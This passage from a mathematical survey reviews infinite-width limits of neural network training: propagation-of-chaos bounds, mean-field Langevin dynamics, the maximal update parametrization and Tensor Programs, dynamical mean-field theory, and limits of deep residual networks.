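In the noiseless scalar example, G is the constant √n m(0), training contributes $-(1-e^{-t})\sqrt n\,m(0)$, and the sum is $e^{-t}\sqrt n\,m(0)$.

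Pham and Nguyen prove that over any fixed time interval of length $T$, the real weight equals the ideal weight plus $R/\sqrt n$, up to a root-mean-square error of order $1/n$. The moments of the output's magnified deviation converge at a rate of about $n^{-1/8}$. They assume sub-Gaussian initial weights, hidden layers of equal width, bounded and smooth activations, bounded inputs, a loss with bounded derivative, and training with exact gradients in continuous time. They do not specify how the constants depend on $T$.

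They also found that training can remove the fluctuations of the output. Suppose that the limit starts at a global minimum, so that its weights don't move. For a loss with ℓ″ = 1 at the minimum, the equations reduce to

$$\partial_t\hat G(x)=-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\hat G(x')\big],$$

where K is the tangent kernel, which sums the products of the output's derivatives at x and x′ over all weights. K has no negative eigenvalues, so the variance of the output can't increase. To show that it goes to zero, one must exclude a random component on which K vanishes. This is easy for two layers, but for more it took most of the proof to deal with the covariance between layers.

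If the limit only converges to a global minimum, the variance still vanishes if convergence is fast enough. For a loss that is quadratic near the minimum, such as the Huber loss, a mean-square error that decays like $t^{-c}$ with c > 6 is enough. This result depends on exact gradients. In the scalar example with noisy targets, the variance approaches s²/2 instead of zero.

Their experiment used three-layer tanh networks with 50 to 400 neurons per hidden layer, trained on 100 MNIST images. The histograms of the magnified deviation agreed across widths, as the theorem predicts. The deviation's variance dropped quickly once the networks had reached a global minimum, after about 10,000 iterations. The sampling part stayed constant, so the drop came from R. The theorem takes the width to infinity before the time, so it gives no guarantee for a network of fixed width late in training.

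### A task that takes longer than log n

Some tasks require far longer training than the exponential bound covers. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) studies targets that are polynomials in the projection of a d-dimensional Gaussian input onto one unknown unit vector w*. The target's expansion in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution, starts at a degree k called the information exponent.

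Consider a neuron whose weight vector w has length 1 and whose alignment with the unknown direction is α = |w·w*|. While α is small, it grows roughly like

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\alpha^{k-1}.$$

A random vector starts with α of order $1/\sqrt d$, so for k > 2 the neuron takes about $d^{(k-2)/2}/(k-2)$ units of time to align with the direction. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, this is 500 units. With C = 1, the factor $e^{CT}$ is then about 10²¹⁷, which is too large for any realistic width to offset.

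### Dynamics that forget their errors

Errors do not accumulate if the training dynamics contract, that is, pull different states together. One can make the dynamics contract by adding the Gaussian noise and weight penalty of Mei and colleagues (2018), which drive the neurons towards the distribution with the lowest free energy. Later authors call training with this noise and penalty mean-field Langevin dynamics.

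A logarithmic Sobolev inequality makes the contraction quantitative. It bounds the relative entropy between the current distribution and the equilibrium by a multiple of the rate at which diffusion reduces this entropy. A large entropy must therefore fall quickly, and the decay is exponential. A finite network satisfies only a "defective" inequality with an additional error. In simplified form, the excess free energy E per neuron obeys

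$$\frac{dE}{dt}\le-c\Big(E-\frac Bn\Big),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad E(t)\le e^{-ct}E(0)+\frac Bn,$$

and the contribution of finite width stays of order 1/n however long training lasts.

In 2022, Fan Chen and co-authors proved an error bound for such dynamics that is uniform in time. In *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), Nitanda and co-authors sharpened the defective inequality for two-layer networks. This removes an exponential dependence on the regularisation coefficient from the finite-width term in the estimate of how many neurons and iterations are needed. They also derived a method for combining separately trained networks into one predictor. Glasgow and colleagues point out, however, that relying on the logarithmic Sobolev inequality tends to move the exponential factor into the training time. When the noise is weak, the constant c can be exponentially small,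 so the network stays close to its limit but the limit can take exponentially long to converge.

A strong penalty can produce contraction without added noise. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, consider SGD with steps of size α/n, a fresh example at each step and a ridge penalty, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Let A bound the labels, B the contribution φ of a neuron, and M its gradient, and let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of that gradient in the weights. If the penalty coefficient λ exceeds

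$$\lambda_*=(A+B)\Lambda+M^2,$$

then one step brings any two networks that see the same example closer together, once n is large enough. A new sampling error of order 1/√n enters per unit of time, but old errors decay like $e^{-\alpha(\lambda-\lambda_*)t}$, so their sum stays of order 1/√n.

Guillin and colleagues bound both the typical size of deviations and the probability of large ones. A Lipschitz function of the weights, such as the output at a fixed input, deviates from its expected value by more than r with probability at most $2\exp(-c\,nr^2)$, with the same c > 0 at all times. This requires initial weights and data with suitable tails, such as those of distributions with bounded support. The Wasserstein distance between the whole empirical measure and its limit converges more slowly in high dimensions, so they also use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages over one-dimensional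 projections and gives rates that do not depend on the dimension. An extension covers contributions that grow linearly with the weights.

The condition on λ is very restrictive. Apply one SGD step to two neurons in the same network. Both see the same prediction error, which is at most A + B, so their distance shrinks by a factor of at most

$$|1-\gamma\lambda|+\gamma(A+B)\Lambda<1,\qquad\gamma=\alpha/n.$$

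All neurons therefore converge to each other. Late in training, the network computes the function φ(x; θ) of a single neuron, so the theorem does not cover long training of networks that learn many features.

### Neurons that speed up at different times

Glasgow and colleagues keep the noiseless dynamics and look more closely at how errors grow. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between a real neuron and its ideal copy. To first order,

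$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=D_t(i)\,\Delta_i-\frac1n\sum_jH_t(i,j)\,\Delta_j+\varepsilon_i(t),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ contains the sampling errors and terms of second order in Δ. The matrix $D_t(i)$ describes how an ideal neuron's velocity depends on its own position, and $H_t$ how it depends on the positions of the others. $H_t$ is positive semidefinite, because when a joint displacement of the neurons changes the output, gradient descent works against the change. In the scalar example D = 0 and H = 1.

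Besides ignoring the favourable sign of H, Grönwall's inequality treats every neuron as if it were always in its most unstable position. In the task above, D is about $(k-1)\alpha^{k-2}$ while a neuron is finding the unknown direction. This equals $(k-1)$ times the growth rate of log α, so between times s and t an error in this neuron grows by a factor of at most

$$\exp\Big(\int_s^t(k-1)\,\frac{d\log\alpha_r}{dr}\,dr\Big)=\Big(\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

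Since α rises from about $1/\sqrt d$ to at most 1, the factor for a typical neuron is at most of order $d^{(k-1)/2}$. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, this bound is about 32,000, far below 10²¹⁷.

The interaction could still make errors grow exponentially. One neuron might amplify an error and pass it through H to a second neuron that has yet to speed up, which amplifies it again, and so on. To exclude such chains, the theorem assumes that the effect of an error in one neuron on the others, averaged over all neurons far from the target directions, is at most of order 1/T. This is plausible when the neurons are spread out, because nearly orthogonal neurons interact weakly. Close to the target directions the interaction is strong, so the proof instead uses local convexity, which requires errors there to shrink at a rate of at least a constant times the root-mean-square prediction error.

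Under these conditions, a width and number of training examples polynomial in d and T are enough to keep the network close to its limit up to time T. The theorem also requires fixed output weights, weight vectors of length 1, and a target made of finitely many neurons arranged symmetrically. For the task above, with even polynomials and k ≥ 4, it guarantees learning with at least $d^{13k}$ neurons and $d^{11k}$ examples. For d = 10 and k = 4, the guarantee requires at least 10⁵² neurons.

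The simulations suggest that far fewer neurons are needed. Glasgow and colleagues trained a network alongside a much wider one that contained the same initial neurons, and used the wider one in place of the limit. With 32 input dimensions, the mean-square difference between the two networks' outputs fell at least as fast as 1/n as the width n increased, starting from the smallest width, 4,096. This difference also decreased almost steadily during training, whereas the distance between matching neurons seemed to grow linearly with time. They looked for targets on which propagation of chaos fails, including ones that violate their assumptions, and found none. They did not systematically vary the input dimension d, so the experiments do not establish how the necessary width depends on it.

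Fixing the length of the weight vectors prevents rare neurons from dominating the output of an infinite network. In such a network, a fraction of roughly $\exp(-d^{(k-2)/k})$ of the neurons starts with an unusually good alignment of $d^{-1/k}$. If the weights can grow freely and the activation is homogeneous, these neurons can grow exponentially and dominate the output after a time of order $d^{(k-2)/k}$. A network of polynomial width almost surely contains no such neuron and needs a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$. For k = 4, the infinite network would learn in a time of order √d and the finite one in a time of order d, so the limit would not describe the finite network for most of its training.

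### Bounding the output for all times

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, gave up control of individual neurons and obtained a bound on the output that holds forever. They do not need noise, a penalty or local convexity. Their main condition concerns how quickly the limit learns. If $\mathcal L_t$ is its mean-square error, apart from unavoidable noise in the labels, then

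$$S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt$$

must be finite. A decay like $t^{-c}$ with c > 2 is sufficient.

The matrix D is an average of the prediction error times a second derivative of the activation, so its size is at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$. As the limit fits the target, the destabilising term disappears, and over the whole of training it multiplies errors by at most $e^{CS}$. The sampling error, however, remains at the end of training and keeps pushing the neurons. Consider a direction in which H has a small eigenvalue λ, so that

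$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-\lambda X+e,\qquad X(t)=\frac e\lambda\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

The push e acts through the output, so it is at most of order $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. The displacement X can reach $1/\sqrt{\lambda n}$, which grows without bound as λ approaches zero, but its effect on the output, $\sqrt\lambda\,X$, is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The neurons can therefore drift far from their ideal copies, but only in directions that hardly affect the output.

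The second-order terms grow with the drift, and the proof controls them only up to a time t* of order $n^{1/6}$, ignoring the dimension and constants. After t*, it uses the fact that gradient descent never increases the loss. Let f* be the target, $f^n$ the output of the finite network and f that of the limit. Both stay at least as close to f* as they were at t*, so with root-mean-square norms

$$\|f^n_t-f_t\|\le\|f^n_t-f^*\|+\|f_t-f^*\|\le\|f^n_{t^*}-f_{t^*}\|+2\sqrt{\mathcal L_{t^*}}.$$

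If $\mathcal L_t$ decays like $t^{-c}$, its value at t* is about $n^{-c/6}$. The squared output error is therefore at most of order $(d/n)^{\min(c,6)/6}$ at all times, up to logarithms and constants. A decay like $t^{-3}$ gives $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the full rate d/n requires $t^{-6}$, the same threshold as in Pham and Nguyen's variance result. If we know only that S is finite, the proof gives $(d/n)^{1/3}$.

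The theorem requires a smooth activation that grows at most linearly, bounded initial weights and fixed output weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to hold for trained output weights too, but have not checked all the details. Similar bounds hold for finite step sizes and finite training sets. The constant grows exponentially with S, and so with the length of any initial plateau in the loss. If the plateau has length log d, the constant grows only as a power of d, which covers tasks with information exponent 2. For k ≥ 4 the plateau is polynomially long and the bound is too large to be useful, but the 2025 theorem still applies. In 2020, Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden bounded the late fluctuations under a decay like $t^{-4}$, but only by taking the width to infinity first.

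### Several trained hidden layers

The finite-width bounds above that hold for all times apply to networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, Tsipory and colleagues bound the expected loss at all times under their noisy training rule, but they do not compare the networks with a mean-field limit. Glasgow and colleagues mention one earlier comparison over polynomially long times, by Ren, Zhou and Ge, for a special multilayer architecture with a bottleneck and a symmetric target.

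Part of the argument about the output still works in deeper networks, as the linear equations for $R_i$ show. The term with ℓ″ damps errors in the output at any depth, and the terms with ℓ′ fade as the limit fits the data. The coefficients are harder to control, as are the second-order terms that the linear equations leave out. With one hidden layer and fixed output weights, the destabilising term acts on each neuron separately, and its size is at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$ with a fixed C. In a deeper network, $\partial^2f/\partial w_r\partial w_i$ couples different layers and contains products of their weights. A similar proof would need bounds on these products that hold for all times, in the finite network as well as in the limit, but the known bounds get worse as T grows. Pham and Nguyen already found the movement of the weights delicate to control in their infinite-width result.

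The condition on S is also hard to verify, because the global convergence theorems for fully trained multilayer networks give no rate. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna proved exponential decay, which would make S finite, but only for three-layer networks with a frozen first layer.

Contraction is hard to prove for different reasons. The uniform bounds for Langevin dynamics require the loss to be convex in the distribution of the neurons, which fails for the lower layers of a deep network. A ridge penalty would give contraction only if it exceeded the Lipschitz constant of the drift, but the drift contains products of unbounded weights and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

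## Larger random weights: Tensor Programs and dynamical mean-field theory, 2020–2026

In a mean-field network with independent initial weights, the neurons of a middle layer become alike because each one averages n independent terms. If the weights have mean zero, the sum of these terms is typically of size √n, so dividing it by √n instead of n gives a random number of order one, which differs from neuron to neuron however wide the layer is. Common initialization schemes have the same effect because they give each hidden weight a variance of order 1/n and sum the weighted inputs without rescaling. The infinite-width limit of such networks is the main alternative to the limits described so far.

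### The maximal update parametrization

Take the three-layer network

$$h_j=w_j\cdot x,\qquad z_j=\sigma(h_j),\qquad H_k=\sum_{j=1}^nW_{kj}z_j,\qquad f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^na_k\,\sigma(H_k),$$

in which $w_j$ and $a_k$ start at order one. The middle sum has no prefactor here, so in mean-field scaling its weights would start at order 1/n. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proposed the maximal update parametrization (μP), in which each $W_{kj}$ starts as an independent Gaussian with variance 1/n. The training steps are the same in both scalings. With $g_k=a_k\sigma'(H_k)$, one step changes a middle weight by

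$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\,\ell'\,g_k\,z_j.$$

μP and mean-field scaling therefore differ only in the initial size of the middle weights. They coincide for two-layer networks, which have no middle weights.

| Scaling | Initial size of middle weights | Initial size of output weights | Middle neurons at the start | Change in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1/n | 1/n | alike | order 1 |
| μP | 1/√n | 1/n | different | order 1 |
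| Kernel regime | 1/√n | 1/√n | different | order 1/√n |

The table describes a three-layer network with independent mean-zero initial weights, and the sizes include any prefactors. μP uses the middle-layer size from the kernel regime and the output-layer size from mean-field scaling.

In μP, a middle-layer weight moves by only about 1/n per step, much less than its initial size of 1/√n. These changes still matter because each is proportional to the incoming signal $z_j$, so on a similar input the n changes in a neuron's sum reinforce each other and add up to order one. The initial weights are larger, but they have random signs, so their contributions partly cancel and also add up to order one. The parametrization is called "maximal update" because every layer's update changes the signals as much as it can without making them grow with the width.

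Standard initialization also gives the output weights size 1/√n. Yang and Hu show that a learning rate of order one then changes the output by order n in one step, so the rate has to shrink like 1/n, and the features then barely move. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under the standard parametrization but stayed constant under μP.

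They also classified a family of parametrizations in which powers of n set each layer's multiplier, its initial variance and the learning rate. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, if the signals stay finite as n grows and training changes the output, then either the features of the last hidden layer change by order one or training amounts to kernel regression. Features that change by $n^{-r}$, for any r > 0, already lead to kernel regression. The theorem requires hidden signals of order one at the start of training, so it does not classify mean-field networks with several hidden layers and mean-zero weights.

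### One gradient step

A single step of SGD shows what the larger weights do to the limit. Let the input x be a number, and let $w_j$ and $a_k$ be standard Gaussians. By the central limit theorem, the $H_k$ are approximately independent Gaussians with variance $\mathbb E[z^2]$. The output f tends to zero, because it is an average of terms with independent mean-zero factors $a_k$, so ℓ′ becomes deterministic. In the backward pass, neuron j of the first hidden layer receives the signal

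$$p_j=\sum_{k=1}^nW_{kj}\,g_k,$$

which is also approximately Gaussian, with variance $\mathbb E[g^2]$. The step then changes the first two layers to

$$w_j^+=w_j-\eta\,\ell'\,x\,\sigma'(h_j)\,p_j,\qquad W_{kj}^+=W_{kj}-\frac\eta n\,\ell'\,g_k\,z_j.$$

Now feed in a new input $x^+$, and mark all new signals with a plus. The middle neurons receive

$$H_k^+=\sum_jW_{kj}\,z_j^+\;-\;\eta\,\ell'\,g_k\,\frac1n\sum_jz_j\,z_j^+.$$

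The second sum is an average over the first hidden layer, and it converges to $\mathbb E[zz^+]$. The first sum looks like another case for the central limit theorem, but $z_j^+$ is not independent of $W_{kj}$. It depends on $p_j$, which contains the term $W_{kj}g_k$. This term changes $z_j^+$ by about $W_{kj}\,g_k\,\partial z_j^+/\partial p_j$. When the forward pass multiplies by $W_{kj}$ again and sums over j, the result is

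$$g_k\sum_jW_{kj}^2\,\frac{\partial z_j^+}{\partial p_j}\;\longrightarrow\;g_k\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial z^+}{\partial p}\Big],$$

because $W_{kj}^2$ is 1/n on average. The derivative is $-\eta\,\ell'\,x\,x^+\sigma'(h_j)\,\sigma'(h_j^+)$. Altogether,

$$H_k^+\approx\underbrace{G_k^+}_{\text{Gaussian}}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta\,\ell'\,\mathbb E[zz^+]\,g_k}_{\text{average over neurons}}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta\,\ell'\,x\,x^+\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(h)\sigma'(h^+)]\,g_k}_{\text{correction}}.$$

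$G_k^+$ has mean zero, variance $\mathbb E[(z^+)^2]$ and covariance $\mathbb E[zz^+]$ with the old signal $H_k$. The correction arises because the backward pass uses the transpose of the forward pass's matrix. The backward pass sends $g_k$ through the weights $W_{kj}$, and the next forward pass returns a copy of $g_k$ to neuron $k$ through the same weights. $H_k^+$ is generally not Gaussian, because $g_k=a_k\sigma'(H_k)$ generally isn't.

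A network without an activation function shows the size of the effect. Let both inputs and the target be 1, let the loss be half the squared error, and let η = 0.1. Then ℓ′ = −1 and $g_k=a_k$, so each of the last two terms equals $0.1\,a_k$. The output weights become $a_k+0.1H_k$, and the new output is

$$\mathbb E\big[(a+0.1H)(G^++0.2a)\big]=0.2+0.1=0.3.$$

Each of the three layers of weights contributes 0.1. Leaving out the correction would give 0.2, because the first layer's entire contribution would be missing. In mean-field scaling, the output after this step would be only 0.1, because $H_k$ and $p_j$ both vanish at the start and only the middle layer can move.

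Earlier calculations of gradients often treated the transposed matrix as independent of the original. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, gives a condition under which this assumption leads to the correct tangent kernel at initialization. In the three-layer example, the assumption doesn't affect the first backward pass, but it fails in the second forward pass. To isolate the effect, Yang and Hu also analysed an artificial training rule that removes the correction by sending errors backwards through an independent copy of the matrix. They compared the computed limits for both rules with networks of 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer, averaged over 100 random initializations, and found good agreement over a few steps. Networks with quadratic activations approached their limit more slowly than linear ones, and Yang and Hu attribute this to heavier tails.

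### Why the process remembers its past

After t steps, the middle matrix equals its initial value plus t products of backward and forward signals. Let superscripts count the steps, and let $P^s$ be the Gaussian part of the backward signal $p^s$. Repeating the calculation gives

$$H_k^t\approx G_k^t+\sum_{s<t}\big(\theta_{t,s}-\eta\,\ell'_s\,\mathbb E[z^sz^t]\big)\,g_k^s,\qquad\theta_{t,s}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial z^t}{\partial P^s}\Big].$$

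This formula contains the neuron's own backward signals from all earlier steps, and $G_k^t$ has covariance $\mathbb E[z^sz^t]$ with each earlier $G_k^s$. Predicting the neuron's next signal therefore requires its history. The mean-field equations require no history, because the current weights, as functions of the neuron labels, determine all velocities.

The finite network has no memory either, because its current weights determine the next step. Memory appears when the description leaves out the n initial weights in each neuron's row and keeps only the signals they have produced. The proof makes this precise. Yang's *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proceeds by induction, adding one signal vector at a time. Suppose that training has so far computed the products WX = Y and WᵀU = V, where the columns of X and U are earlier signals. Given these results, the Gaussian matrix W has the same distribution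 as

$$M+\Pi_1\widetilde W\,\Pi_2.$$

M is the conditional mean, $\widetilde W$ is an independent copy of W, and the projections $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ remove only a bounded number of the n dimensions. The next product Wz is therefore the sum of a part determined by the earlier signals and a fresh Gaussian part. Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) credits this technique to Erwin Bolthausen's 2012 work on spin glasses.

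Memory makes the limit hard to compute. Each new forward signal adds a Gaussian variable that is correlated with all the earlier ones, so t steps require on the order of t² covariances. The expected values rarely have closed formulas. They do for polynomial activations, but the degree of the polynomials grows like $2^t$. Random sampling can estimate the expected values without such formulas, but the errors compound as training proceeds.

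### What the Master Theorem proves

A Tensor Program is a computation built from three kinds of instruction: multiplying a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function coordinate by coordinate, and averaging over coordinates. Yang and Hu write the whole of SGD in this form, not just the first forward and backward pass. The Master Theorem then gives the limit. For vectors $v^1,\dots,v^m$ in the program and a suitable function ψ,

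$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(v^1_i,\dots,v^m_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^1,\dots,Z^m)$$

with probability one. The rules of the previous two sections determine the random variables $Z^1,\dots,Z^m$.

The numbers $v^1_i,\dots,v^m_i$ are the history of neuron i, such as its forward and backward signals at successive steps. The theorem states that the empirical measure of these histories has a deterministic limit. Since the neurons of a layer are exchangeable, this is equivalent to chaos, meaning that any fixed number of neurons become independent copies of one random process in the limit. At finite width they are still dependent, because they share ℓ′ and the matrix.

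The conditions are milder than those of the mean-field theorems. The loss derivative ℓ′ must depend continuously on the prediction, and the activation derivative σ′ must be pseudo-Lipschitz, meaning that its change between two points is at most their distance times a polynomial in their size. ReLU doesn't meet the condition on σ′ because its derivative jumps at zero. Another version of the theorem replaces the smoothness requirement with a property called rank stability, which should hold generically but is difficult to check.

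In the two-layer case, the initial weights can be any pseudo-Lipschitz function of a Gaussian, such as its cube, whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. Such weights have finite moments of every order, and they still do after a fixed number of discrete training steps. Because the steps are discrete, there is no need to prove that a differential equation has a unique solution. The Master Theorem does not cover training times that grow with the width, and it gives no rate of convergence. Yang and Hu think a quantitative version is possible but did not prove one.

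The framework covers far more architectures, including residual networks and transformers, than the mean-field theorems do. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended it to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. These optimizers apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient matrix, so the update is not just a product of a backward and a forward signal. The program therefore needs a new instruction for nonlinear outer products.

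### Weights that are not Gaussian

The conditioning argument relies on Gaussian matrices, but many practitioners draw initial weights from a uniform or truncated distribution. Golikov and Yang (2022) proved in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* that only the variance of mean-zero hidden weights affects the limit. The entries of a matrix can have different distributions, but they must be independent with variance 1/n, and for every m ≥ 3 their m-th moment must be at most a constant $\nu_m$ times $n^{-m/2}$. The constants may grow with m at any speed, so this moment condition too is weaker than a sub-Gaussian one.

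For the input and output weights, and for biases, the whole distribution matters. A first-layer neuron adds up only d inputs, and d stays fixed as the network widens, so no central limit theorem erases the details. Golikov and Yang illustrate this with a two-layer network that uses the same weights $u_i$ twice,

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nu_i\,\varphi(u_ix),$$

where φ(s) = s for |s| ≤ ½ and φ(s) = 0 otherwise. If every $u_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then f(1) = 0. If the $u_i$ are standard Gaussians, which also have variance 1, f(1) tends to about 0.031.

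The proof interpolates between Gaussian and non-Gaussian matrices and requires much smoother activations. All their derivatives must exist and grow at most polynomially. This excludes ReLU, although smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the same kind of limit with methods from physics in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) describes a large random system by one typical unit in random fields, and the statistics of those fields must agree with the unit's behaviour. Bordelon and Pehlevan wrote the probability of an entire training history as an integral and averaged it over the initial matrices. For each hidden matrix, this average produces an exponential with three terms in its exponent. The first contains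 products of forward signals at two times and makes the forward field Gaussian. The second does the same with backward signals for the backward field. The third couples the two fields and introduces the correction from the transposed matrix.

For a three-layer network with one training example, the sum over earlier steps becomes an integral over earlier times:

$$H(t)=G(t)+\int_0^t\big[A(t,s)-\ell'(s)\,C(t,s)\big]\,g(s)\,ds,$$

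$$C(t,s)=\mathbb E[z(t)z(s)],\qquad A(t,s)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\delta z(t)}{\delta P(s)}\Big].$$

The correlation function C is the covariance of G and also weights the past updates of W. The response function A measures how much a brief push to the backward field at time s changes a first-layer neuron's output at time t. The backward field obeys a similar equation. Both functions are averages over the process that they help to define, so one solves the equations by guessing C and A, simulating many typical neurons, recomputing the averages, and repeating until they stop changing. With N training examples, the signals become vectors with N entries, and C and A become N × N matrices for each pair of times.

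This derivation is not a convergence theorem. Rigorous versions of DMFT exist for a different limit. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, let the number of examples N and the input dimension d grow in proportion, while the number of neurons m stays fixed. The large random matrix is then the data matrix X. Its product with the weights gives the neurons' inputs, and the gradient contains its transpose, so the same kind of memory arises. Let θ(t) be the m weights attached to one input coordinate. In the noiseless case, the typical coordinate obeys

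$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=u(t)-\nabla R(\theta(t))-\Gamma(t)\,\theta(t)-\int_0^tK(t,s)\,\theta(s)\,ds,$$

with a Gaussian force u, a regularisation penalty R, and functions Γ and K that the process itself determines.

They proved that this system has a unique solution and that the empirical distribution of the d coordinates converges to it. The theorem assumes that the entries of X are independent and sub-Gaussian, and that the loss and penalty have Lipschitz derivatives up to a certain order. The empirical distribution of the starting weights must also converge in every Wasserstein distance $W_p$, as it does for independent draws with all moments finite. The theorem covers repeated passes over the data with small batches, but only for stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time model of SGD with Brownian noise. Simultaneous work by Fan and Wang showed that SGD itself has a slightly different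 limit. Since the width is fixed, the theorem does not justify DMFT for wide networks, where the random matrix consists of weights.

### The case for each scaling

The 1/n limit is much easier to analyse because its equations have no memory and Nguyen and Pham's theorem bounds the error. The proofs of global convergence for networks of any depth also rely on this limit. In deeper networks, however, independent initial weights make the middle neurons collapse. Correlated weights can avoid this, but Yang and Hu call them very unnatural. They also report in a footnote that Gaussian weights of size 1/√n were crucial for performance. The neuronal embedding cannot represent such weights, because their variance in mean-field units grows with the width.

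The 1/√n limit matches the usual initialization of hidden layers and keeps neurons in the middle layers different from one another without special preparation. Its main weakness is the lack of error bounds for trained networks. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, proved explicit bounds of order 1/√n in Wasserstein distance for a broad class of architectures, but only for random networks before training.

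Yang and Hu's experiments on real tasks are evidence for feature learning over kernels, but they do not distinguish μP from mean-field scaling, because the two are the same for the linear networks with one hidden layer that they used. They chose these networks because deep nonlinear limits take so much computation. The infinite-width limit of such a network with d inputs and d′ outputs trains exactly like a network with d + d′ neurons and a special initialization. On a word-analogy test, accuracy rose from 41.6% with 256 neurons to 42.6% with 1,024 and 43.3% in the limit, while the kernel limit's accuracy was close to zero. In a test of learning handwritten characters from one example each, the μP limit reached 66.4%, compared with 47.8% for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network.

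Two reviews from 2026 treat the approaches as complementary. Huang and Deng group mean-field theory and DMFT together as descriptions of changing features, and identify the effects of finite width and finite data as the main area for further research. Simon and colleagues cite infinite-width limits as part of the evidence for an emerging theory of deep learning, and discuss μP separately, as part of a theory of hyperparameters. They describe this emerging theory as emphasising accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. By that standard, the computation it requires is a greater drawback of the 1/√n limit than its lack of error bounds.

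Practitioners use μP mainly to choose learning rates. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the best learning rate becomes independent of width when every layer's update has the maximal size, so it can be tuned on a small model and reused on a larger one. The paper's examples include language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Tuning this way requires knowing only the powers of n in the scaling, without solving the limit equations.

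## Residual networks, where depth does the averaging, 2020–2026

Kaiming He and co-authors introduced residual networks in 2015. Each block in these networks only adds a correction to the signal it receives, and transformers, the architecture behind large language models, share this design. Because the averaging can happen along the depth, networks of this kind have limits that start from ordinary independent weights, as μP does, but also come with error bounds for trained networks.

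### Small random steps and the mean ODE

For residual networks, L counts the blocks, M (the hidden width) the units in each block, and D (the embedding dimension) the coordinates of the state h. Each block computes

$$h^\ell=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{m=1}^M\phi(h^{\ell-1},z^{m,\ell}).$$

In a perceptron block, a unit is a neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v, and $\phi(h,(u,v))=v\,\sigma(u\cdot h/D)$. In an attention block, which combines information from different words of a text, a unit is one attention head.

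Without the randomness, the forward pass is a standard way to solve a differential equation numerically. In *Training (very) deep ResNets*, Peyré (2026) describes each block as an Euler step of length 1/L. If the weights follow a smooth function z(s) of depth s = ℓ/L, the state approaches the solution of dh/ds = φ(h, z(s)), with an error of order 1/L. But Peyré warns that independent initial weights jump from one block to the next, so they do not follow a smooth function.

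Averaging solves this problem. Take a short stretch of the network that contains a fraction δ of the blocks, and hence δLM units. The state barely changes along the stretch, so its total change is close to a sum of δLM independent terms, divided by LM. The expected value of this sum is δ E[φ(h, Z)], and its random part is only of order $\sqrt{\delta/(LM)}$. As LM grows, the state follows the mean ODE

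$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb E\big[\phi(h(s),Z(s))\big],\qquad h(0)=x,$$

where Z(s) is a random unit at depth s. For a simple check, let h be a number that starts at 1, and let φ(h, z) = zh, where z has mean 1 and variance 1. The mean ODE is dh/ds = h, which ends at e ≈ 2.718. A network with 100 blocks has an average output of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.705. Its standard deviation is 0.27 with one unit per block and 0.027 with 100.

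In practice v usually starts with mean zero and independent of u. The expected value above is then zero, and the untrained network passes its input through unchanged in the limit. In the multilayer mean-field networks of earlier sections, mean-zero weights prevented training. Here the skip connections still carry the input forward and the error signal b backward, so the first step moves v by −η σ(u·h/D) b. Each unit's outgoing weights are now correlated with its feature, and the expected value becomes −η E[σ(u·h/D)²] b. The units also stay different from one another, because each applies its own u to the state.

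### Limits that needed wide blocks

In 2020, Lu and co-authors let the depth L and width M both go to infinity while keeping D fixed. According to Chizat, Ding and co-authors then proved an error bound of order 1/L + 1/√M for the trained network, using initial weights correlated across depth. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard studied training in the same limit.

In these limits, each block converges to its own infinite-width average. But D and M usually grow together in real networks. In the Llama 3 language models, for example, M is between three and four times D. When D and M grow together, each block keeps random fluctuations of order one. Chaintron and colleagues report that researchers generally regarded the fixed-D limit as unrealistic for this reason.

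### Training at a fixed embedding dimension

Chizat proved that M doesn't need to grow. The initial weights are independent sub-Gaussian draws, and training uses gradient descent with the learning rate raised by a factor of LM. With N training examples, an ideal unit at depth s follows

$$Z_{k+1}(s)=Z_k(s)-\frac\eta N\sum_{i=1}^N\partial_z\phi\big(h_{k,i}(s),Z_k(s)\big)^{\!\top}b_{k,i}(s),$$

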